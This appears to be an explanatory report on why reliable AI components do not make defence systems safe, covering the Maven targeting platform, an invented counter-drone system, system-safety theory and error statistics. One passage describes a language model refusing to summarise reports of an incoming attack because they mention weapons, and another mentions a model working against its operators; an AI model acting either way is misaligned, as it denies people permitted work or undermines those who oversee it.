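# Integrating AI Models into Defence Systems: Why Safe Components Do Not Guarantee a Safe System

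## How AI models are built into defence systems

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models to search sensor data, propose targets, draft reports, steer vehicles and monitor the networks that bases depend on. In nearly all of these uses, the model is one part of a larger system. It works on data from radars, cameras and databases that other organisations maintain, and its output goes to more software and then, usually, to a person who acts on it. A model that does well in its own tests can still contribute to a disaster when it is used in such a system, so good components do not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

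Some ordinary words have fixed meanings in this report. A *component* is a part with its own function and specification, such as an AI model, a radar, a database or a display. The *system* is all the parts that together produce the outcome, including people, procedures and data sources, so a targeting system includes the analyst as well as the software. An *interface* is any point where one part passes data, control or responsibility to another, and either part may be a person. The *integrator* is the organisation that joins the components into the system that the armed forces deploy. *Operating conditions* are the environment, inputs, workload and opponent that a part or system meets in use.

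US government documents may call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term instead. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order does not change existing statutes or contracts, and for now SI covers what the law defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The new term therefore does not indicate a new capability. Executive Gov reported that Air Force Materiel Command had published a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy", which consisted of data standards, software tools and staff training.

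### The model as a component

An AI model is a mathematical function that can be written as y = f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of a video frame or the words of a question. The output y might be a label with a score (truck, 0.91) or the next fragment of a sentence. The *parameters* θ are adjustable numbers. A small image classifier has millions of them, and the large language models behind chatbots have many billions.

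No engineer sets those numbers by hand. In the simplest form of training, people collect n example inputs and mark the right output for each. A program then adjusts θ, a little at a time, to make the average error small:

(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here L is a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's output and the marked answer. The developer specifies correct behaviour only through this sum, which covers n inputs, and through the design of the function itself. For every other input, the developer hopes, often with good reason, that the function will generalise from the examples to similar inputs.

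An altimeter comes with a document that gives, for any air pressure within its range, the height it should show and the error its maker allows. Nobody can write an equivalent document for a model that recognises military trucks, covering every angle, season, camouflage net and smear on the lens. The buyer instead gets a measure of average performance, such as the share of trucks the model found in a collection of test images. A person can usually judge whether the label on a single picture is right, but no document specifies in advance the right label for every picture the camera will ever take. An AI model therefore fits the definition of a component a little awkwardly, since its specification is mostly statistical.

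General-purpose models do not even have a fixed list of tasks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the narrow models that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. A test of a narrow model at least covers a known task and a version that will still be in use next month.

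### Where the models sit

Image recognition is the oldest major military use of AI models. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Satellites pose the same problem on a larger scale. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's technology chief, who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Vision models search the images first, looking for vehicles, people or launchers. The software draws a yellow box around each one it finds, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

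A *decision-support system* is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is built for the Pentagon by the data-analytics company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system ranks targets by importance, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a course of action, including the munitions to use. A language model inside the platform lets officers ask questions in plain English and finds patterns across thousands of detections. According to Military Times, it also drafts legal justifications for strikes.

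It is hard to establish which language model did this work during the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the operations, who said that Anthropic's model Claude was among those installed on Maven and had become central to the campaign. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement crediting a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with the efficiency behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) summarised the statement, which was part of a lawsuit over the turbines that power an xAI data centre. The Pentagon had good reason to stress its dependence on Grok in that case. The two accounts may both be true, since several models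 can run on the platform at once. By then the Pentagon had also broken with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and according to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of AI vendors with access to its most classified networks rose from one to eight on 1 May. A system can evidently keep its name and interface while a central component is replaced.

Maven has spread fast, under a Pentagon policy that favours rapid adoption. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior official put the number at about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, and Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (both quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, and the system processes some 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes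 Maven available service-wide*). These are the Pentagon's own numbers, mostly from officials who were promoting the programme, and they don't show how many of the 13,000 targets a model found first. The user counts also combine very different kinds of work. The Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and other newer uses include logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

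General chatbots reach far more people. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's secure platform for commercial models, started with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Stanley said "maybe 80,000" people used AI anywhere in the department before the platform. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports Stanley's claim of up to 2 million users a week for September 2026, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher figure. About half a million count as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

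Much of this is office work, but office work is hard to separate from operations. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain whose team embeds with units described two of its tools. One, which the team built in a tent at Fort Campbell, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The other cut a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. In a case like the first, the integrator is a few soldiers, and the model's developer may never learn what they have connected it to. An intelligence analyst can also simply paste a chatbot's reading of a document into a report, as happened in a case involving a Chinese ship's cargo, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

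In vehicles, a model's output goes to motors and control surfaces as well as to a screen. Models help a drone hold its course, recognise an object or track it as it moves. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian semi-autonomous drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where the targets are in the open. Such differences in operating conditions can matter more than differences between models. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the outlet require an operator to command the strike itself.

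Operators of power and communications networks use models mainly for forecasting and monitoring. A grid operator may have one model that predicts the next day's demand from the weather and past consumption, and another that flags unusual readings from an electrical transformer. In a data network, similar models detect failing equipment or traffic that resembles an intrusion. Some models also change settings directly, for instance by rerouting traffic, without a person approving each change. Military bases commonly buy electricity and bandwidth from civilian suppliers, so a defence system, in the sense used here, can include a model that the armed forces neither bought nor tested.

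### From a camera to a strike order

Public descriptions of Maven are detailed enough to follow one video frame through it. The frame comes from a camera on a drone that a defence manufacturer built and a military unit flies. A data link carries it to the platform, which combines it with data from many other sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count CSIS cites from Manson's book on the project. Each source has a military data owner, the unit or agency that keeps it up to date and controls who may see it. Many of the sensors came with their own data formats, so someone has to convert the data.

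The vision model comes next. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for imagery and maps, became responsible for producing such models for Maven in 2022. Private firms contribute technology to the wider system, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* lists Amazon, Microsoft, ECS Federal and L3Harris among them. The vision model outputs a box, a label and a position, which together contain far less information than the original picture.

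Palantir, as integrator, supplies the software that places this box on the shared map beside radar returns, friendly forces and records of known sites. Those records also have owners, and they can be out of date. According to preliminary findings, an outdated record led to the missile strike on a school at Minab on the first day of the Iran war. An analyst checks the label. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that AI is meant to do the initial screening, and people the higher-level analysis and verification.

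Palantir's software may then pass the detection to a language model supplied by a commercial AI company. In March 2026 Palantir showed how Maven could take in detections from an outside AI system and pass them to language-model "agents", programs that carry out several steps on their own, for questions and analysis. In another of Palantir's examples, the agent also recommended next steps. In this arrangement, one model's output becomes another's input, and the two models' developers need not have communicated with each other.

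Another algorithm ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. Sensors then send back images of the result, which the system can use to produce a new target list within minutes.

Stanley has said that before Maven, the same work took eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS rightly presents this as a measure of productivity, but gives no count of wrongly chosen targets for either cell. Moving detections by hand was slow and surely produced mistakes, but it also put a person at each interface who might notice that something looked odd.

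### A counter-drone system for a base

Maven is too large and too secret to use for calculations, so the example below is a smaller system. The system and all its figures are invented, but systems of this type do exist. Manson reports that technology from the defence company Anduril, primarily counter-air systems, was in use in the Iran war.

The hypothetical system protects a military base against small attack drones. A radar and a camera detect objects in the sky. A tracker links successive detections of the same object into a *track*, the object's path over time. A classifier, the only AI model in the system, labels each track as hostile or not hostile.

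| Part | Takes in | Passes on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar echoes and light from objects near the base | Positions, times and images | Sensor manufacturers |
| Classifier | Images and movement data for one track | The label "hostile" or "not hostile" | AI developer |
| Tracker | Successive detections, and the classifier's label | One labelled track per object | Integrator |
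| Operator display | Labelled tracks | A map, with an alarm for each hostile label | Integrator |
| Operator | The map, the alarms and anything else within sight or hearing | An order to fire or to hold | The base |
| Interceptor | The order and the track's position | A small guided drone that rams the target | Weapons manufacturer |

In an example with invented figures, the system handles 1,000 tracks on a typical day. Ten are hostile drones, and the rest are birds, light aircraft, hobbyists' drones and the base's own drones. The AI developer tested the classifier on its own, before the integrator connected it to anything, and found that it detected 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flagged 2% of the others.

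## Reliability, safety and the argument from parts to whole

The two test figures for the invented classifier measure *reliability*, the probability that a part or system does what its specification says, under stated conditions, for a stated time. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses, such as the death of civilians or one's own forces, and only a whole system in its setting can be safe. The aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson (2013) uses the example of a valve in *An Introduction to System Safety*. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it holds back and what happens when it opens.

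The US Air Force learned from its early nuclear missiles that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. While it was developing the Atlas and Titan in the 1950s, each designer was responsible for the reliability of one component, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole missile system. Many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the 71 missiles had exploded in their silos during tests. Leveson points out that the Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, which could not explain the loss of missiles without pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management, and the discipline of system safety grew out of that finding.

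### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson's best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, turned to enter the atmosphere and never made contact again. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software would shut off the descent engines (SpaceNews, *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*). The engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the ground. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software would have begun acting on the sensor data at a height of 40 metres and, because a touchdown was already recorded, cut the engines at once. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

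That sequence is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL, which managed the mission, gives premature engine shutdown as the probable cause in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The review board had "little doubt" about this but could not rule out other causes.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*. The legs behaved normally, and the software responded to the leg signal as its requirements specified. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander, whereas in a *component failure accident* something breaks, and a more reliable part might have prevented the loss.

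Other accounts are less clear-cut. The JPL board wrote that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Dr. Dobb's reports that the software was supposed to ignore the false signals, but that the requirement did not describe them. Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, told Congress that the software had no requirement to clear them. The spacecraft's designers probably wanted the signals ignored but never put this into the software's specification in a form that programmers could build to. In that case, Leveson is right about the written specification and the board about the intention behind it. Testing did not reveal the problem either. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) reports that the test plans did not require anyone to check that the software was immune to such signals. Young also testified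 that the sensors were miswired in the test of the whole lander, and that nobody repeated the test with the wiring corrected.

Before the landing, a JPL team of more than 50 senior experts had listed premature engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

Conversely, a part can be unreliable but safe. Railway engineers design signals to turn red when a circuit breaks, so a faulty signal delays trains without harming passengers. People can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances, while the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed their instructions and had an accident.

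Many defence systems have no equivalent of the red signal. If the counter-drone system at the invented base shuts itself down whenever a part fails, it cannot shoot at a friendly helicopter, but it also cannot stop an attack. Leveson's starker example is nuclear weapons, where the best protections against accidental detonation also make a bomb less likely to detonate when someone orders it to.

### What safety means for a weapon

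Weapons are designed to do harm, so a safe weapon is one that avoids unintended harm. The main US standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), defines safety more broadly, as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury" and several other kinds of damage. Read literally, this would make every working missile unsafe. However, the standard's procedure aims to prevent *mishaps*, which it limits to events that cause "unintentional" death, injury or damage. An interceptor that destroys a medical helicopter by mistake has therefore caused a mishap, while one that destroys a hostile drone as intended has not.

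A strike is harder to classify when it goes exactly as ordered but the target is a building that a database wrongly lists as military. The deaths of the civilians inside are unintentional, so the strike seems to count as a mishap. But the same standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event", and this strike was planned. The standard's definition of a mishap mentions planned events only to include the environmental damage they cause.

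A revised edition came out in September 2023, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists it as current. A month later, Hales's *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023) presented the change to a defence industry conference together with the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, which suggests that the department had begun to connect the two subjects.

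Defining safety as freedom from unacceptable losses avoids the puzzle, because this definition does not depend on what anyone planned. It also covers losses that are hard to call "unintentional". If a hostile drone gets through a base's defences and kills soldiers, the base was not safe, even though the enemy intended those deaths.

### The argument from parts to whole

People who expect good components to make a safe system rely on an argument that they usually leave unstated. For a system with n parts, let Aᵢ be the conditions under which part i is meant to work, and Gᵢ the behaviour its specification requires under those conditions.

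1. Each part meets its specification: whenever Aᵢ holds, so does Gᵢ.
2. In the combined system, all the conditions A₁ to Aₙ hold.
3. If G₁ to Gₙ all hold, the system cannot enter any hazardous state.
4. Nothing that the specifications leave out can cause a loss.

Therefore the system is safe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its four premises must also accept that the system is safe. If the parts meet their specifications and the conditions hold, every part behaves as promised. That behaviour keeps the system out of hazardous states, and no loss can come from anywhere else. But tests of separate components, however thorough, are evidence only for the first premise, that the parts meet their specifications. In Leveson's account, Mars Polar Lander's parts met theirs, and it crashed because the specifications together allowed a hazardous state.

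AI models cause trouble at every step of this argument, starting with the claim that each part meets its specification. The invented classifier can miss one hostile track in 20 and still match its test figure exactly, so meeting its specification does not guarantee that it will identify the next hostile drone. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce a scale that engineers use for safety functions such as an emergency shutdown. The lowest of its four levels allows the function to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, while the highest allows at most 0.01%. Miss rates and shutdown failure rates are not quite the same thing, but a classifier that misses 5% of attackers would fall in the lowest level.

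It is often impossible to know whether the assumed conditions hold in the combined system, because nobody wrote them down. Leveson points out that a car's brakes have not failed if the driver applies them too late to stop, since they worked as designed in a situation they were not designed for. Something similar happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the US accident investigators, who found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing truck. The driver was still able to use Autopilot on that road.

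Military users can just as easily take a model out of its range. Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence that large language models perform poorly in languages other than English, especially Arabic, and report that Israeli forces nonetheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. Their claim that neural networks "cannot solve tasks" outside the data they learned from is too strong, since models often cope with inputs unlike any in their training. But users have no dependable way to know beforehand which unfamiliar inputs a model will handle.

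Even for ordinary software, Leveson's account of past accidents casts doubt on the claim that the specifications together rule out every hazard. In 2012, she traced nearly all the serious accidents involving software over the previous 20 years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and thought the worst problems arose when nobody understood what the software should or should not do. That lack of understanding is normal with a general-purpose language model, because its tasks are open-ended, so the integrator has no complete specification for the model to combine with those of the other parts.

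The last premise, that nothing outside the specifications matters, fails most often because of people and organisations. In March 2018 a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a poor safety culture. No specification of the car's vision software would have covered any of these. The premise can also be true when the integrator delivers the system and become false later without anyone changing a component, because work routines drift. On the day the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, the officer who was supposed to see that the loading doors were closed had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as had become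 common practice.

### When proven parts do add up

There is a serious objection to all this. Engineers build safe things out of proven parts every day, and modern life would be impossible if they had to start from nothing each time. Computer scientists have even given the practice a rigorous form, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Its basic rule concerns two parts, M₁ and M₂:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨C⟩.

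The expression ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ means that if M₁ runs where A is true, B will be true. The sign ∥ means that the two parts run together. The rule is that if the first part guarantees B whenever A holds, and the second guarantees C whenever B holds, then the two together guarantee C whenever A holds. Whoever joins the parts does not need to know how either one works internally.

This works in one part of the counter-drone system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the radar reports every object's position once a second, to within 5 metres (A). Engineers might prove from this, and from a limit on how fast small drones can fly, that the tracker's estimate is never more than 15 metres off (B). The interceptor's manufacturer might prove that, given a starting estimate that accurate, its guidance can find and ram the drone (C). If both proofs are correct, the integrator can rely on C as long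 as A holds.

The simple rule does not cover parts that depend on each other. If two people each promise to pay once the other has paid, neither breaks the promise when nobody pays. The classifier and the tracker depend on each other in a similar way, since the classifier uses the track's movement data and the tracker uses the classifier's label. Computer scientists can handle such loops by reasoning step by step through time. They show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each part meets its guarantee for one more step if the other has met its own so far. The integrator has to prove separately that these conditions hold.

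For the classifier, the guarantee and the assumption are hard even to state. The guarantee would have to be something like "the label is 'hostile' if and only if the object is hostile". But a hobbyist and an attacker can fly the same commercial drone along the same path, producing identical images and movement data, and no function of those inputs, trained or programmed, could label both correctly. The assumption is just as hard to write. Another part cannot check whether "the picture is clear enough", and "the picture resembles the test images" needs a definition of resemblance that nobody has. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of trained networks, for example that the label on a given image will not change if every pixel changes by less than a small amount. This proof of stability is useful, but it does not show that the label is correct.

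A weaker version of the rule allows for errors. If M₁ fails to deliver B with probability at most p, and M₂ fails to deliver C despite B with probability at most q, then C fails with probability at most p + q. The arithmetic is sound, but p has to be the error rate in the combined system's operating conditions, and the developer measured it under different conditions.

A better use of the rule is to assume as little as possible about the model. A *runtime monitor* is a simpler, separately verified part that watches a system in use and overrides it when a limit is about to be crossed. If the base must never fire across its own runway, a monitor can block every such order, whatever label the classifier produces. The proof then holds for any model, provided the position data are sound. The system must also tell hostile drones from harmless ones outside the forbidden zone, and the monitor does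 not help with that.

Engineers safely combine proven parts when they can state what each part needs and what it delivers, but they still check the resulting system as a whole. Khlaaf and Myers West point to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson starts from the losses and works down, instead of trying to build up to safety from the parts. Most accident models describe a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson (2004) accepts that such chains suit component failures and fairly simple systems, but her alternative treats an accident as a failure of control. Every system has *safety constraints*, rules about what must never happen, and an accident follows when nothing enforces them adequately. *System safety engineering* (2014),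 a summary of her theory, gives an example from the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where the constraint was that the toxic chemical methyl isocyanate must never come into contact with water.

Controllers, which may be people, software, managers or regulators, enforce the constraints. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process works and what state it is in. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality. The controller may then do something unsafe, omit something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Mars Polar Lander's software carried out a correct action, engine shutdown, at the wrong time because it had recorded a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air.

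In the counter-drone example, the operator's model of the sky comes mostly from the display. Suppose the display freezes for 20 seconds as a medical helicopter arrives. The operator could make a series of sensible decisions and still shoot the helicopter down. An investigator looking for a single failure in a chain of events would find the frozen screen. Leveson would also ask why the screen gave no sign that it had frozen, why the operator had no second way to check, and who had approved that design.

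The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents in complex systems were inevitable, but Leveson thinks designers can find and remove dangerous interactions in advance. After any accident, an analyst using her theory can name a constraint that nobody enforced, so the theory is useful to an integrator only if hazard analysis methods based on it find such gaps beforehand. People can also find the right hazard and then wrongly dismiss it, as the JPL team showed.

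Her distrust of probabilities applies less well to AI models. She argues that an engineer who knows enough about a design error to give it a probability should remove the error, not measure it. This was right for the lander's software, which a small change would have fixed. But the developer of a classifier may know that it misses 5% of hostile drones and have no way to remove those errors. Somebody then needs that figure to decide whether the rest of the system can tolerate them.

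### Two meanings of "safety"

AI laboratories use "safety" mainly for properties of the model. They measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. They study *alignment*, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend. They also test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

A model can do well on all of these and still contribute to a disaster. A perfectly aligned assistant that works from an outdated database can recommend the wrong building. Refusals can also create a hazard. If an officer at the base asks a language model to summarise reports of an incoming attack, and it declines because the reports describe weapons, the refusal delays the defence, even though the same behaviour earns a good score in the laboratory.

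Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse the laboratories of "safety revisionism". They argue mainly that measures of alignment and capability cover what a model is meant to do or could do, but omit the hazards that arise when it works as intended in a particular setting. They also object to the laboratories' use of terms borrowed from engineering, such as *safety case*, which means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They write that Google DeepMind has treated the safety case as a source of safety targets and a measure for reducing risk, when its purpose is to show that a system meets a target already set. They fear that officials who see a familiar term will approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". In their view, democratic institutions should set the targets, which means deciding how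 many deaths are acceptable, but the laboratories have taken over that decision by default.

The complaint about terminology is well founded, and it matters in practice in defence because procurement officials do read "safety case" in the older sense. The authors are less convincing when they dismiss worries about models acting on their own as speculative. A model that worked against its operators would be a hazard to a base in the traditional sense, and a test for that behaviour provides evidence about whether a component can meet any specification.

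In an earlier and gentler criticism, Dobbe wrote in 2022 that research on AI safety had concentrated on the inside of the model, its objective, data and parameters, and neglected how people use it. His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can correct a bias in its output, but if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will go on making more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version, creating a loop that correcting the model alone cannot break. Dobbe also admits that it would be naive to expect the methods of system safety to transfer easily to AI, because the models are so flexible that it is hard to say what one is trying to control.

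Work on the model still matters. If the rest of the system stays the same, a better classifier makes the base safer where preventing a loss depends on recognising something, as when the operator has seconds to judge a drone. Khlaaf and Myers West grant that capability tests can be constructive when adapted to systematic thinking about safety. For instance, a test showing that a language model can write working attack code gives the integrator a reason to keep the model away from the base's weapons network. For the classifier, the integrator would want the developer to replace the single figure of 95% with separate rates for each type of drone, range, light level and kind of weather, and to list the untested conditions.

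## What a model's test score says about the combined system

Even with separate rates for every condition, the operator would not know how far to trust an alarm. That depends partly on what share of the objects in the sky are hostile, which a test of the classifier does not measure.

### Rare targets and false alarms

On a typical day in the invented example, 10 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile. The classifier detects 95% of them, which gives 9.5 true alarms on average. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 tracks, which gives 19.8 false alarms. Of the 29.3 alarms a day, only 32% are real. The general formula is

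P(hostile | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Here d is the detection rate (0.95), f is the false-alarm rate (0.02) and π is the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that are hostile (0.01). The developer can measure d and f, but π depends on the place and the day. If half the tracks in the developer's test were hostile, 98% of the alarms were correct. At a quiet base with one hostile drone in 1,000 tracks, about 5% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. During a raid with 100 hostile drones in 1,000 tracks, 84% would be correct.

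Even if the classifier caught every hostile drone, only 34% of its alarms would be real. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this classifier labels 98% of tracks correctly, while one that called every track harmless would score 99%.

Rarity also makes the detection rate hard to measure. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) give the example of a model that detects periscopes. The available images show mostly empty ocean, and nobody can collect a large and varied set of real periscope images. Developers can simulate the missing images, but they can't ensure that the simulations resemble what an enemy will do in a future war.

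A system in which 32% of alarms are real may still be a good one. The classifier reduces the number of tracks the operator has to examine from 1,000 a day to about 29. If the operator has a minute to look at each object through binoculars, the false alarms do little harm. But if the interceptor launches on the alarm alone, about two in three launches are at something harmless, even though the classifier's test score is the same.

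### Misses that come in runs

An average error rate also leaves out how the errors are spaced. In another invented version of the system, the classifier judges ten video frames a second and misses a hostile drone in 5% of them. The tracker drops the track after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, so that a miss on one frame makes a miss on the next no more likely, the probability that any given five frames are all misses is

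0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003.

At that rate the tracker would lose a drone about once every four days of continuous footage, and an engineer might reasonably ignore the problem.

But frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If the drone has the sun behind it in one frame, it will have the sun behind it in the next. Suppose that after each miss, the next frame is 90% likely to be a miss too. The probability of five in a row is then

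0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3%, which is about 100,000 times higher. The tracker would now lose a drone about twice in every minute of footage.

The developer's figure is 5% in both cases. When misses are linked, runs of them start less often but last ten frames on average. Testing on whole approaches and recording the longest run of misses in each would show this difference, which a test on single pictures in random order can't.

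The same error can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. An integrator might require five "hostile" labels in a row before the alarm sounds. A bird that looks like a drone in one frame will probably look like one in the next four, so the integrator would be wrong to treat the frames as independent and calculate that this rule will eliminate almost all false alarms.

### Scores from other conditions

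Reported scores for Maven's object recognition vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the model identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy about a week after the first combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early work in Somalia. The two accounts concern different deployments, and perhaps different measures. A model can label most real objects correctly while most of its detections are false, as the base-rate calculation shows.

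The most detailed figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts correctly identified 84%. These figures are dated, since the developers have had at least two years to improve the models, but no newer accuracy figure appears to be public.

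Officials have talked more about speed since then. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to minutes in a recent exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Errors also move through such a cell faster, so accuracy matters more.

SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, presents computer vision as technically mature and blames institutions for failing to use it. That may be fair for satellite images that analysts can study at leisure, but it fits other uses less well. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated. Models trained on a huge amount of Pacific data could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the effort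 stalled, partly because fitting them to many types of drone was very difficult. In July 2026 the Army was assessing a real system similar to the invented one, a small interceptor drone with automatic target recognition. A senior sergeant major involved thought the technology was improving but still needed work, according to Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*.

Scores fall in new conditions because a model learns from a limited set of examples. Manson says that early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. US staff collected more satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the models overnight. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate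 in those conditions. A model's inputs can also gradually stop resembling the ones in its test as dirt builds up on a lens, a landscape alters, or a manufacturer updates a sensor's software.

Hospitals have had the same trouble with models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Kroll and Berzins report that the predictions became less useful over time in some hospitals, and that a model that worked well in one hospital could do worse in another. Possible reasons include differences in how care teams make and record decisions, so the predictions could get worse even if the patients' bodies had not changed.

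A model usually gives no reliable warning when this happens. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting model that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If the next component in the system treats that 90% as a measured probability, it will pass on the model's errors as if they were 90% likely to be correct.

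An average over mixed conditions can rank the worse model first. In an invented comparison, model A finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather and 50% in fog, while model B finds 85% and 40%, so A is better in both. But if A's developer tests it mostly in fog (80% of images) and B's developer tests mostly in clear weather (also 80%), A scores 58% and B scores 76%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Reporting a separate rate for each condition avoids it, but Kroll and Berzins point out that only someone who knows the field can say which subgroups need separate rates.

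### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Fog does not adapt to a classifier, but an enemy can. The average error rate in a test is

Σ P(x) · e(x),

where P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The developer's test set fixes one version of P. In an attack, the opponent has a large part in choosing P, and will put as much weight as possible on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

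Suppose 5% of the hostile tracks in the test are drones that approach in one particular way, and the invented classifier misses all of these and no others. An opponent who discovers this can send every drone that way, and the miss rate in the attack will be close to 100%. The developer's figure of 5% would still be an accurate report of the test.

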